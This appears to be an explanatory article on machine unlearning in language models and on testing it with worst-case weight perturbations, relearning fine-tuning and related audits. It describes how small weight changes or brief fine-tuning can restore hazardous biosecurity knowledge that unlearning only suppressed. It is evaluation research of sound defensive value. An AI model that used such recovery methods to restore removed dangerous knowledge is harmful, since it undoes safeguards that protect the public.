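# Worst-case weight perturbation as a test of whether unlearning removed information from a model

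## Machine unlearning and why testing outputs is not enough

Machine unlearning aims to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed the idea in 2015. Privacy law drove much of the early work, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that their data be erased, and a model may have memorised some of it. With the arrival of large language models, authors and publishers also wanted copyrighted text removed, and developers wanted to remove the knowledge needed to help someone build a weapon.

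In each case somebody has to check whether the information is gone. The common method is to ask the model questions and score its answers. In worst-case weight perturbation, an evaluator instead changes the model's weights slightly, in whichever direction best restores the forgotten material, and measures how much comes back.

### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The small language models common in unlearning research have about seven billion of them. Researchers treat all the weights as one vector, θ, so they can measure the distance between two versions of a model and describe a change to the weights by its direction and length.

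Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. A language model's loss on a text is lower when the model gives higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that has already been trained, usually with far less data.

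In this procedure, each example changes many weights, and other examples change the same ones, so a fact has no single location from which someone could later delete it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *TOFU*, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 invented authors. None of the four unlearning methods they tried could make a model properly forget some of the authors while preserving its performance on the others.

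### The forget set, the retain set and retraining

An unlearning task starts with a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, data on which the model should still perform well. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

Retraining from scratch without the forget set removes that data's influence by definition, so the retrained model serves as the reference for successful removal. But retraining is far too expensive to do for every deletion request, which *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the rising cost of training language models. Developers also cannot save up requests and process them together, because each request can have its own deadline. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under a rule that allows 30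 days for each request, so the developer must finish the first deletion before the second request arrives.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 works, describes a form of exact retraining that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' outputs. To delete data, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. The scheme scales badly because small shards mean many models to train and store, while large shards mean more computation for each deletion. Most work on large models therefore uses approximate unlearning instead, which edits the existing weights.

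Researchers still need a retrained baseline for comparison, and they usually get one by working at a small scale. Lee and colleagues started with a base model that had never seen the relevant texts. They fine-tuned one copy on the forget and retain sets together and another on the retain set only. The second copy is the retrained baseline, and producing it required a fine-tuning run instead of a full training run.

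### The usual objective and the methods that fill it in

Most approximate methods fit one template. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \ \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

where D_f is the forget set and D_r the retain set. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss ℓ_r is often just the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The number λ, zero or larger, sets how much the retain set counts; at zero nothing protects the rest of the model's abilities. It has no natural scale. Fan and colleagues searched for a good value between 1 and 2.5 with one method and between 800 and 1,600 with another, because the losses involved measure quite different things.

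Gradient ascent is the crudest choice of forget loss. It increases the ordinary loss on the forget set, which is meant to approximately reverse the training on that data. But the loss has no upper bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient ascent can keep making equally large updates for an example the model has already forgotten, and that the model soon produces gibberish on everything. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set, so that training lowers the loss there while raising it on the forget set.

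Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a brake on the climb. For a prompt x with answer y from the forget set, it minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model being modified assigns to the answer, π_ref is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β is a positive constant. As the ratio of π_θ to π_ref approaches zero, the gradient of the expression shrinks. As β approaches zero, this effect disappears and the gradient becomes that of gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

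Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes before its output, rather than its output probabilities. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) choose one layer and train the model to move that layer's activations on forget-set text towards a large, fixed random vector. Later layers then receive little usable information. A retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. RMU needs to change the weights of only three layers.

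Influence-function updates directly estimate where the weights would have settled without the forget set, and shift them there. The estimate uses the gradient on the forget set and the curvature of the training loss (how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change). For models whose loss has a single bowl shape, this method can come with a formal guarantee. Deep networks do not have such a loss, and their full curvature matrix is too large to compute, so researchers approximate the matrix.

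Fine-tuning on the retain set alone drops the forget term. Networks tend to lose abilities that further training does not exercise, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The method relies on this effect to remove what the network learned from the forget set.

### What a score on WMDP or MUSE means

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 questions. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) counts 1,273 in the biosecurity part, WMDP-Bio. The questions are meant to test knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of dangerous information, rather than the dangerous information itself, and experts screened out anything sensitive.

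The score is the share of correct answers. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A successfully unlearned model should score close to that while keeping its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Li and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, scored 63.7% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 31.2% after RMU, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The forget set for the biosecurity part consists of research papers and does not contain the test questions, so a method has to suppress a whole field of knowledge using only samples from it.

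WMDP is still in regular use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it to compare a new method with NPO and RMU. WMDP's weakness as a test of whether unlearning removed information is that it has no retrained baseline. The off-the-shelf model learned the hazardous knowledge in its original training, and nobody has trained a matching Zephyr-7B without it. Chance accuracy has to serve as the baseline instead, but it is imperfect because a model that never saw the forget set might still get some questions right from general biology.

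MUSE, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, does include the baseline. Its two tasks are forgetting a set of BBC news articles and forgetting the Harry Potter books. Three of its scores concern the forget set.

- VerbMem gives the model the opening of a passage and measures how closely its continuation matches the real text.
- KnowMem asks questions about the content and measures how closely the answers match the correct ones. Both scores use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs here from 0 to 100.
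- PrivLeak measures whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was once in the training data, compared with how well the outsider would do on the retrained baseline. A value near zero is good, and a large value in either direction is a leak.

On the MUSE news task, the target KnowMem score is 33.1, which is what the retrained baseline scored without ever being trained on the articles. The original model scored 63.9. The baseline scores above zero because some answers are guessable and because word overlap gives credit for words unrelated to the fact in question. Gradient ascent and NPO, each without a retain loss, both scored 0.0 on KnowMem, but they also scored 0.0 on questions about the retain set, which means they had wrecked the model.

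The scores can also diverge. On the news task, NPO with the ordinary training loss on the retain set reduced VerbMem to 1.2, far below the retrained baseline's 20.8, but KnowMem stayed at 54.6. The model had stopped reciting the articles but could still answer many questions about them. Its PrivLeak was 105.8, far outside the range of -5 to 5 that Lee and colleagues accept, because the loss on the forgotten articles had become so abnormally high that it revealed they had been in the training data.

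### A low score that did not last

Even a score that matches the baseline reflects only the model's outputs on one set of questions. Maini and colleagues consider a model that declines to answer any question about a certain person. Its score would be as low as intended, but nobody could tell from the score whether the model still contained the information. Dorna and colleagues note that language models often fail to state facts that their weights still encode. They cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

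Li and colleagues were aware of the problem and tested more than the model's answers. Working with CUT, the forerunner of RMU, they trained simple classifiers to identify the correct option from the unlearned model's activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out the knowledge. On a larger model, the search succeeded against the original version within 50 steps but got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though they tried only two questions. These results are real evidence that the method does more than teach a model to refuse, but neither check tests what happens when the unlearned model's weights are changed.

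Fan and colleagues applied NPO with a retain loss to Zephyr-7B, using the WMDP biosecurity material as the forget set. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell to 26%, which is chance level, so by this measure the unlearning looked successful, although MMLU accuracy also fell, to 44%. They then tested whether the forgotten performance would return through relearning, in which the unlearned model is fine-tuned on a little data. After one pass over samples from the forget set, accuracy rose to 43% with 20 samples, 61% with 40 and 63% with 60. Li and colleagues had measured 63.7% for the same model before any unlearning, so 40 samples restored roughly nine-tenths of the accuracy that NPO had removed.

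It seems likely that most of the knowledge was still in the weights and that the brief fine-tuning made it usable again. The fine-tuning may also have taught the model some of the material afresh, since the samples came from the forget set, but this seems unlikely to be the main explanation. A few dozen extracts from research papers can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions across the field, and one pass over them is very little training.

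Zhang, Xia and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge forgetting at nearby weights as well as at the weights that unlearning produced. Relearning samples those nearby weights haphazardly, since the weights it reaches depend on which examples the evaluator picks, how many there are and how the fine-tuning runs. Even if one run recovers nothing, another might recover a great deal. A stricter test would fix in advance how far the weights may move, then search within that limit for the change that recovers the most information.

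## Removed, suppressed or hard to reach

Before setting such a limit, an evaluator has to decide what the search should detect. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes, and an engineer deletes the part of its final layer that scores one of them. The network can no longer name that class, so its error on those images is 100%, as it would be for a network retrained without them. This is the simplest form of suppression, because the output is gone but the other weights are unchanged and still carry the information. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, call this "hiding" and use it as a baseline for their method.

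Information is removed only if no method can recover it from the weights. Hard-to-reach information falls between removed and suppressed. It remains in the weights, but prompts, classifiers and short fine-tuning runs all fail to bring it out. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, accept that safety might only require hazardous knowledge to be hard enough to access. They prefer the stricter goal of removal because nobody can try every attack. For example, RMU withstood many automated attacks but later failed against hand-crafted ones.

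### If the answer had been different

Deeb and Roger's paper, from October 2024, defines removal through a counterfactual. The World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949, that the training data said so, and that a developer trained a model and unlearned the date in the same way. If the unlearning removed the answer, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. They may differ through the randomness of training, but nobody should be able to work out from them which year was the true one. In symbols,

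$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where Y is the answer, treated as a random variable, θ is the weights after training and U is the unlearning procedure. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

With two equally likely years, the mutual information between the year and the weights lies between 0 and 1 bit. If someone can read the correct year from the weights 90% of the time, the mutual information must be at least 0.53 bits. If they are right only 50% of the time, their method has found nothing, but a better method still might. One method that beats chance is therefore enough to show that information remains, while proving removal requires ruling out every possible method.

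The criterion applies only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out that it was founded a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to prevent that inference. A question that asks for a choice between two neighbouring years avoids this problem.

### Indistinguishable from a retrained model

An older definition starts from the data instead of the answer. Zhang, Xia and colleagues give it as (ε, ζ)-indistinguishability. Let Γ be the training algorithm, D the full training data and D_f the forget set. For every set S of possible weights, two inequalities must hold:

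$$\Pr[U(\Gamma(D), D, D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Gamma(D \setminus D_f) \in S] + \zeta$$

$$\Pr[\Gamma(D \setminus D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(\Gamma(D), D, D_f) \in S] + \zeta$$

Any outcome must be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. ζ, which many papers write as δ, allows a small extra margin. With ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0, the two probabilities can differ by at most about 11%. With ε = 50, they can differ by a factor of more than 10²¹, which excludes almost nothing. When ε and ζ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. Because S can be any set of weights, the definition covers every test someone could run on the model. The definition comes from differential privacy, a way of limiting what a published result reveals about any one person's data.

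The two criteria can disagree. If the retain set also gives the WHO's founding date, a retrained model contains the date, and so does an unlearned model that is indistinguishable from it. The mutual information is then positive even though the unlearning was perfect by the data-based definition. Conversely, setting every weight to zero would remove all trace of the date, but the result would be easy to distinguish from a retrained model. Someone who wants their records erased wants something close to indistinguishability. A developer worried about weapons knowledge needs the mutual-information criterion, because the knowledge can be misused whichever document the model learned it from.

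### One model is a single draw

Both definitions concern probabilities over training runs. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so the same code and data produce a different model each time. In the mutual-information criterion, the answer also varies. An evaluator normally has only one unlearned model, and a single draw from one distribution is not enough to tell whether it matches another. Golatkar and colleagues speak of weights as containing information, but acknowledge that information is commonly defined only for random variables and that a trained network has just one set of weights.

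The comparison is possible for a very small model. Golatkar and colleagues trained a linear classifier 100 times with different random seeds to estimate the distribution of weights with and without the forget set. Their method made the two distributions overlap almost perfectly, leaving less than one nat (about 1.44 bits) of accessible information about the forgotten data.

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) extend the idea to small neural networks. In each run they secretly pick half of a pool of candidate examples, train on those and the retain set, and then unlearn them. An auditor guesses from the unlearned model which candidates it was trained on. Guesses that beat chance by enough give a lower bound on ε. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, with a randomly chosen forget set. The bound was 81.5 for fine-tuning on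 the retain set and 79.5 when gradient ascent came first, so both methods fall far short of any useful guarantee.

A low bound is much weaker evidence. For one method with a formal guarantee, Sarmasarkar and colleagues raised the permitted ε as high as 100,000, and the auditor still returned a bound of about zero. The audit also takes many runs of training and unlearning: 50 to calibrate the auditor and another 10 to test it for each of the two figures above. A developer who has unlearned one large language model has only one run. Even with enough runs, the result would describe the procedure rather than that particular model.

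### The same weights from different data

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) go further and argue that no inspection of the weights can prove that a developer unlearned some data. Each training step uses the average gradient over a minibatch, a small group of examples, and different minibatches can have nearly the same average. A dishonest developer can therefore leave the model unchanged and edit the training log, replacing each minibatch that contains the unwanted example with one that lacks it but produces almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The edited log describes a run that never used the example and ended at the same weights.

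Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a training step that used the unwanted example, they drew many random minibatches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update came closest to the logged weights. With minibatches of 1,000 examples, the distance between the forged and logged weight vectors was about one millionth. Large minibatches make forging easier because the variance of an average over b examples falls as 1/b, so they all push the weights in nearly the same direction. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm. A model's owner can credibly claim only to have run a suitable algorithm under outside scrutiny.

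Later work disputes how practical forging is. Baluta and colleagues argue that an auditor should tolerate no gap at all, because computer arithmetic is deterministic and an honest log can be replayed exactly. They also prove that existing forging methods cannot close the gap completely. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) extends their analysis. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under an assumption about how varied the data are, a randomly drawn example almost never works as a forgery, though an engineered one might. *zkUnlearner* (2025) responds to the demand for scrutiny by proposing cryptographic proofs that an owner carried out the unlearning procedure, with defences against two known forging methods.

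Thudi and colleagues argue convincingly against treating closeness to some possible retrained model as proof of deletion. Their argument is weaker against a definition based on probabilities, because ordinary random sampling would hardly ever produce the forged run. They point out that an owner could also rig the sampling until the distributions matched. That seems to be a good reason to fix the sampling procedure in advance, which again means inspecting the algorithm. But if someone can reliably read 1948 from the weights, the weights contain the date, whatever data the forged log lists.

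*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also objects that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, because the auditor never sees the retrained model. It instead uses a statistical test of whether the model's outputs are independent of the removed material. An auditor can run this test, but the test cannot distinguish removal from suppression because it uses only the model's outputs.

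### Measuring information with noise

There is a way to talk about the information in one fixed set of weights. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, add random noise to the weights and see how much the network tolerates before its loss rises. A weight that can be scrambled harmlessly holds no information about the task, while a weight that has to be exact holds a lot. Formally, they choose a distribution Q of noisy weights to minimise

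$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\,[L_D(w)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

L_D is the loss on the dataset, and P is a reference distribution chosen before seeing the data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets how much extra loss is acceptable in exchange for more noise. The information in the weights is the value of the KL term at the best Q.

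A direction tolerates noise with a variance of about β/(2h), where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. This holds when P and Q are both normal distributions, P is very wide and the network is at a minimum of its loss. A direction with 100 times the curvature tolerates noise with a tenth of the standard deviation and holds about 3.3 more bits. The totals depend on the choice of β and P, which Achille and colleagues compare to choosing a unit of measurement.

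Golatkar and colleagues also use noise to erase information. Suppose their procedure moves the trained weights to within a distance d of the weights that retraining with the same random seed would have given. If they add normal noise of standard deviation σ to every weight of both models, the divergence between the two noisy models is at most d²/(2σ²) nats, averaged over seeds. This limits what any method of reading the weights can extract about the forget set. The limit is half a nat when σ equals d and 50 nats when σ is a tenth of d. Enough noise would erase any information but also ruin the network, so Golatkar and colleagues add most of the noise in directions where the retain loss is flat.

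For deep networks, the computable upper limits on the remaining information were very loose. When 100 images were removed from a network trained on CIFAR-10, one version of the method gave a limit of about 33,400 nats. That is more than 300 nats per image, while specifying one of the dataset's ten labels takes only 2.3. Test error rose from 14.4% to 19.8%. The true amount left may have been far smaller, but the limit does not show that the information about the images was gone.

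Noise tolerance can also miss information that unlearning has suppressed but not removed. Suppose a model's early layers still compute a forgotten fact, but a later layer blocks it. The model's loss on that fact is already high, so noise in the early layers barely changes it, and the measure would register little information there even though the fact is intact. Achille and colleagues themselves note that weights may hold information that the network cannot access. Testing with a worst-case weight perturbation involves searching for a change that unblocks the fact, rather than applying a random one that damages it.

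### Recovering a fact or teaching it again

Any test that uses the unlearned material to change the weights may teach the model that material again. The relearning result in the previous section left this possibility open. To control for it, Deeb and Roger took facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out, and split them randomly into two groups, T and V. They made the model unlearn both groups, then fine-tuned it on T alone and tested it on V.

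Fine-tuning on T cannot teach the facts in V, but it can undo a general suppression of facts of that kind. If the same unlearning run suppressed both groups, undoing the suppression for T should also undo it for V. Good performance on V then shows that unlearning left the information in the weights.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. T had 628 questions and V had 157. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions. The model had learned three of the four sets of facts in its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping questions. The fourth set paired randomly generated names with randomly generated birth years, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.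 Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and a method called random incorrect answer, which fine-tunes the model on wrong answers. They kept only settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%.

With every unlearning method, fine-tuning on T recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on facts from original training. Deeb and Roger also increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, but accuracy on V after fine-tuning was still high.

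For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answer had rates below 35%. To find out how much a model could learn from fine-tuning on T alone, Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned one that had never seen the birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference may well be due to chance, since V is small and they took the highest score from several settings.

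The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, so guessing alone produces a rate well above zero. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is still 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. For the birthdays, where the recovery rate was below 35%, the ratio makes unlearning look less effective than it was. Since no model can score above 100%, a rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, hardly distinguishable from that of the model that had never seen the birthdays.

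The birthdays also fit the mutual-information criterion unusually well, because Deeb and Roger actually drew them at random. Testing many independent random birthdays in one model partly makes up for having only one model. High accuracy on V means the mutual information must be high, while accuracy near chance means it is probably low.

The test can show only that information was probably removed, because it can miss hidden facts. Deeb and Roger give the example of an unlearning method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so that fine-tuning on T would not recover V. The test would also miss knowledge that the model reveals only after a password. To see how well the test handles fine-grained hiding, they built a model that was certain to contain the information. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing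 only the second half, while training it to keep other birthdays of the same kind. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays dropped to 35%, and fine-tuning on T brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect information hidden in this artificial way, but Deeb and Roger are unsure how far the result applies to selective hiding that arises naturally.

An early version of the birthday dataset accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, and with that version fine-tuning on T recovered the information. After a reviewer's question exposed the error, Deeb and Roger corrected it, and fine-tuning on T no longer recovered the information. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to undo. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, in which a model is fine-tuned on invented facts and then made to unlearn them, may overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from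 original training. The evidence so far comes from a single dataset.

### Relearning next to a model that never knew

Deeb and Roger's method needs independent facts, which are hard to assemble for many targets, and they say it cannot evaluate the unlearning of a skill such as programming. An evaluator can instead teach the forgotten material to both the unlearned model and a model retrained without it, and compare how quickly they learn it. Golatkar and colleagues did this in 2019. Networks treated with some of their baseline methods matched the retrained network's error on a forgotten class, but relearned the class much faster than the retrained network learned it.

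Dorna and colleagues turned the comparison into a number in *OpenUnlearning* (2025). They fine-tune an unlearned model and a model trained only on the retain set on the same forget set, and calculate

$$r = \frac{m^{a}_{ret} - m^{b}_{ret}}{m^{a}_{unl} - m^{b}_{unl}}, \qquad R = \min(r, 1)$$

where m is a score for knowledge of the forget set, a and b mean before and after the fine-tuning, and the subscripts mark the retain-only and unlearned models. If the retain-only model rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while the unlearned model rises from 0.2 to 0.6, R is 0.5. The unlearned model gained twice as much from the same lesson, presumably because it already had part of the material.

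Dorna and colleagues use R to judge measures of forgetting rather than unlearning methods. They started with about 400 models unlearned on TOFU. For each measure, they selected the models that passed as unlearned by that measure and remained useful, then checked how quickly these models relearned the material. For ROUGE, the word-overlap score, R was 0.48, so many models that passed relearned the material faster than a model never trained on it. R was 0.68 for extraction strength, which reflects how much of a passage a model must be given before it can recite the rest.

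They also tested whether each measure could distinguish 30 models trained on the forgotten facts from 30 that were not. Extraction strength gave the higher score to the model trained on the facts in 92% of pairs, and ROUGE did so in 79%. Any test of removal ought to pass this check, because the correct answer is known for every model.

The relearning comparison needs a retain-only model, which WMDP lacks. It would also give a good R to an unlearning method that slowed down later fine-tuning without removing any information. Deeb and Roger's design needs no retrained model, but it does need independent facts.

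A weight perturbation computed from the forget set also needs one of these controls. The gradient of the loss on an answer depends on that answer, so a large enough step computed from the gradient could add the answer to a model that never contained it.

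## How a worst-case weight perturbation is defined and computed

The test starts from an unlearned model with weights θ_u and a radius ρ, which the evaluator fixes in advance. Among all weight perturbations δ of length at most ρ, the evaluator looks for the one that restores the most performance on the forgotten material:

$$\delta^*(\rho) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho}\ r(\theta_u + \delta)$$

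Here r is the recovery objective, a number that rises as the model regains its performance on the forget set. A common choice is the negative of the ordinary loss on that set. The length ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. For example, changing every weight of a seven-billion-weight model by 0.00001 gives a length of about 0.84. "Worst-case" means worst for the developer who wanted the information removed.

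Fan and colleagues express relearning in almost the same way. Fine-tuning changes the weights from θ_u to θ_u + δ, so relearning is a search over δ with no stated limit on its length. The worst-case test adds that limit. Other evaluations change the inputs instead of the weights. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) adds imperceptibly small noise to forgotten images. At one such noise level, the unlearned model still recognised more than 8% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images.

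Repeating the search at several radii gives the recovery curve. The true maximum of r cannot fall as the radius grows, because a larger radius still allows every smaller perturbation. If a measured curve dips, either the search missed a better perturbation or the evaluator plotted a different score from the one the search optimized, such as accuracy instead of loss.

Nobody can compute δ* exactly for a large network, so every practical method approximates it and may understate how much information is recoverable within the radius.

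### A second adversary in adversarial training

The idea comes from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu et al., 2020), which studied adversarial examples in image classifiers rather than unlearning. Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist these images by training on them, but the resistance generalises poorly. One network withstood attack on 84% of its training images but only 43% of its test images.

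Wu and colleagues noticed that this gap stayed small while the loss was flat around the network's weights, and widened as it became sharper. They therefore added an adversary that changes the weights:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{v \in V}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

The innermost maximum changes each image x_i separately, within a limit ε. The perturbation v changes the network f, so a single v has to raise the average loss ℓ over all the images. The outer minimum trains the weights w to withstand both. Adding v raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%, but the best accuracy at any point in training rose only from 52.8% to 55.4%. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting late in training, and finds that large weight perturbations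 make robustness worse.

Fan and colleagues set up a similar contest for unlearning in 2025:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta + \delta \mid D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

An adversary undoes the unlearning by raising the forget loss ℓ_f. The outer minimization is a training method, so an evaluator needs only the inner maximization, with θ fixed at the weights of the model being tested.

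### One step along the gradient

The cheapest approximation treats r as a straight slope near θ_u. Let g be the gradient of r at θ_u. The first-order Taylor expansion is

$$r(\theta_u + \delta) \approx r(\theta_u) + g^{\top}\delta$$

Only the last term depends on δ. It equals ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. It is largest when the perturbation points exactly along the gradient, so that cos φ = 1, and uses the whole permitted length:

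$$\hat{\delta} = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The predicted gain is ρ‖g‖₂. For a model with two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and a radius of 0.1, the gradient's length is 5, the perturbation is (0.06, 0.08) and the predicted gain is 0.5.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, derived this formula for use in training, and Fan and colleagues apply it to the forget loss. Computing the perturbation takes one gradient. When r is minus the ordinary loss, the perturbation points in the same direction as a plain gradient-descent step on the forget set, so the one-step test amounts to one relearning step of length ρ.

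The approximation ignores curvature, so its leading error is half the curvature along the step, times ρ². Doubling the radius therefore doubles the predicted gain but quadruples this error. At a larger radius, the gradient may point in a quite different direction halfway along the perturbation. The formula also divides by zero when the gradient is zero, which Fan and colleagues assume does not happen.

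### Several steps inside a limit

A more thorough search, called projected gradient descent, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it a standard way to attack image classifiers through their inputs. For weights, it works as follows.

1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point within the radius.
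2. Compute the gradient g of the recovery objective at θ_u + δ.
3. Take a step by adding αg/‖g‖₂ to δ, where α is the step length.
4. Measure ‖δ‖₂, the distance from the unlearned weights.
5. If the distance is greater than ρ, multiply δ by ρ/‖δ‖₂. This scales it back to the radius without changing its direction.
6. Return to line 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete, then score the model at θ_u + δ.

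Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a step leaves δ at (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, so line 5 halves it to (0.3, 0.4).

The limit applies to the distance from the starting weights, not the length of the path, so a search can move along the edge of the permitted region for thousands of steps. But the steps must be long enough to reach the edge. Wu and colleagues' default, once their relative units are converted, is K steps of length ρ/K, so the whole path is no longer than ρ. Line 5 then never has any effect, and a path that bends stops short of the edge.

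*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a version closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Each step multiplies the minibatch gradient by a learning rate, instead of rescaling it to a fixed length, and then brings the weights back within the radius. Zhang, Xia and colleagues apply that procedure to unlearned models.

Foret and colleagues trained image classifiers to have low sharpness, which they estimated using between one and five projected steps. On CIFAR-10, the estimated sharpness at the end of training was 0.17 with one step, 0.82 with two and 2.26 with five. These figures come from separately trained networks, not from different searches on the same weights. But training against a stronger search should, if anything, have produced flatter networks, so the single step probably missed most of the rise in loss. Test error was still 2.77% with either one step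 or five, so an estimate of the maximum can be good enough for training even if it is far too low to use as a measurement.

### Choices that change the result

Saying that a model "showed no recovery at radius 0.4" means little without the details of the search. Most of these details differ among the searches by Wu et al., Wang et al. and Zhang et al., although all three used CIFAR-10.

| | Wu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhang, Xia and colleagues |
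|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Adversarially trained | Trained on images altered to prevent learning | Unlearned |
| Objective | Raise the loss on attacked images | Lower the loss on unaltered images | Lower the loss on the forgotten class |
| Data for the search | Current training batch | 20% of the training set | 10% of the forgotten class's training images |
| Limit | 0.5% of each layer's own length | Euclidean length, up to 2.0 | Euclidean length, including 0.4 and 0.8 |
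| Search | One step | 60 passes over the data, learning rate 0.01 | 60 passes over the data, learning rate 0.01 |

Fan and colleagues allow relearning to minimise either the negative of the forget loss, which raises the forget loss, or the ordinary fine-tuning loss. These objectives can lead to different perturbations. With RMU, for example, an evaluator can raise the forget loss by changing the activations to values that are equally useless. The ordinary loss on the forgotten text seems safer because it falls only when the model predicts the text better.

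The data used to compute the perturbation can be the same as the data used to score it, or separate. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the starting network classified fewer than 15% of ordinary test images correctly. Searching with 10,000 training images (20% of the training set) for a perturbation of length at most 2.0 raised this to nearly 60%. Searching with the 10,000 test images themselves raised it above 85%. Both searches used the same number of images, so the extra 25 points probably came largely from fitting the test images. Wang and colleagues ran the second search to approximate the best accuracy available within the radius. An evaluator of unlearning should keep the search and scoring data separate, as Deeb and Roger did with T and V.

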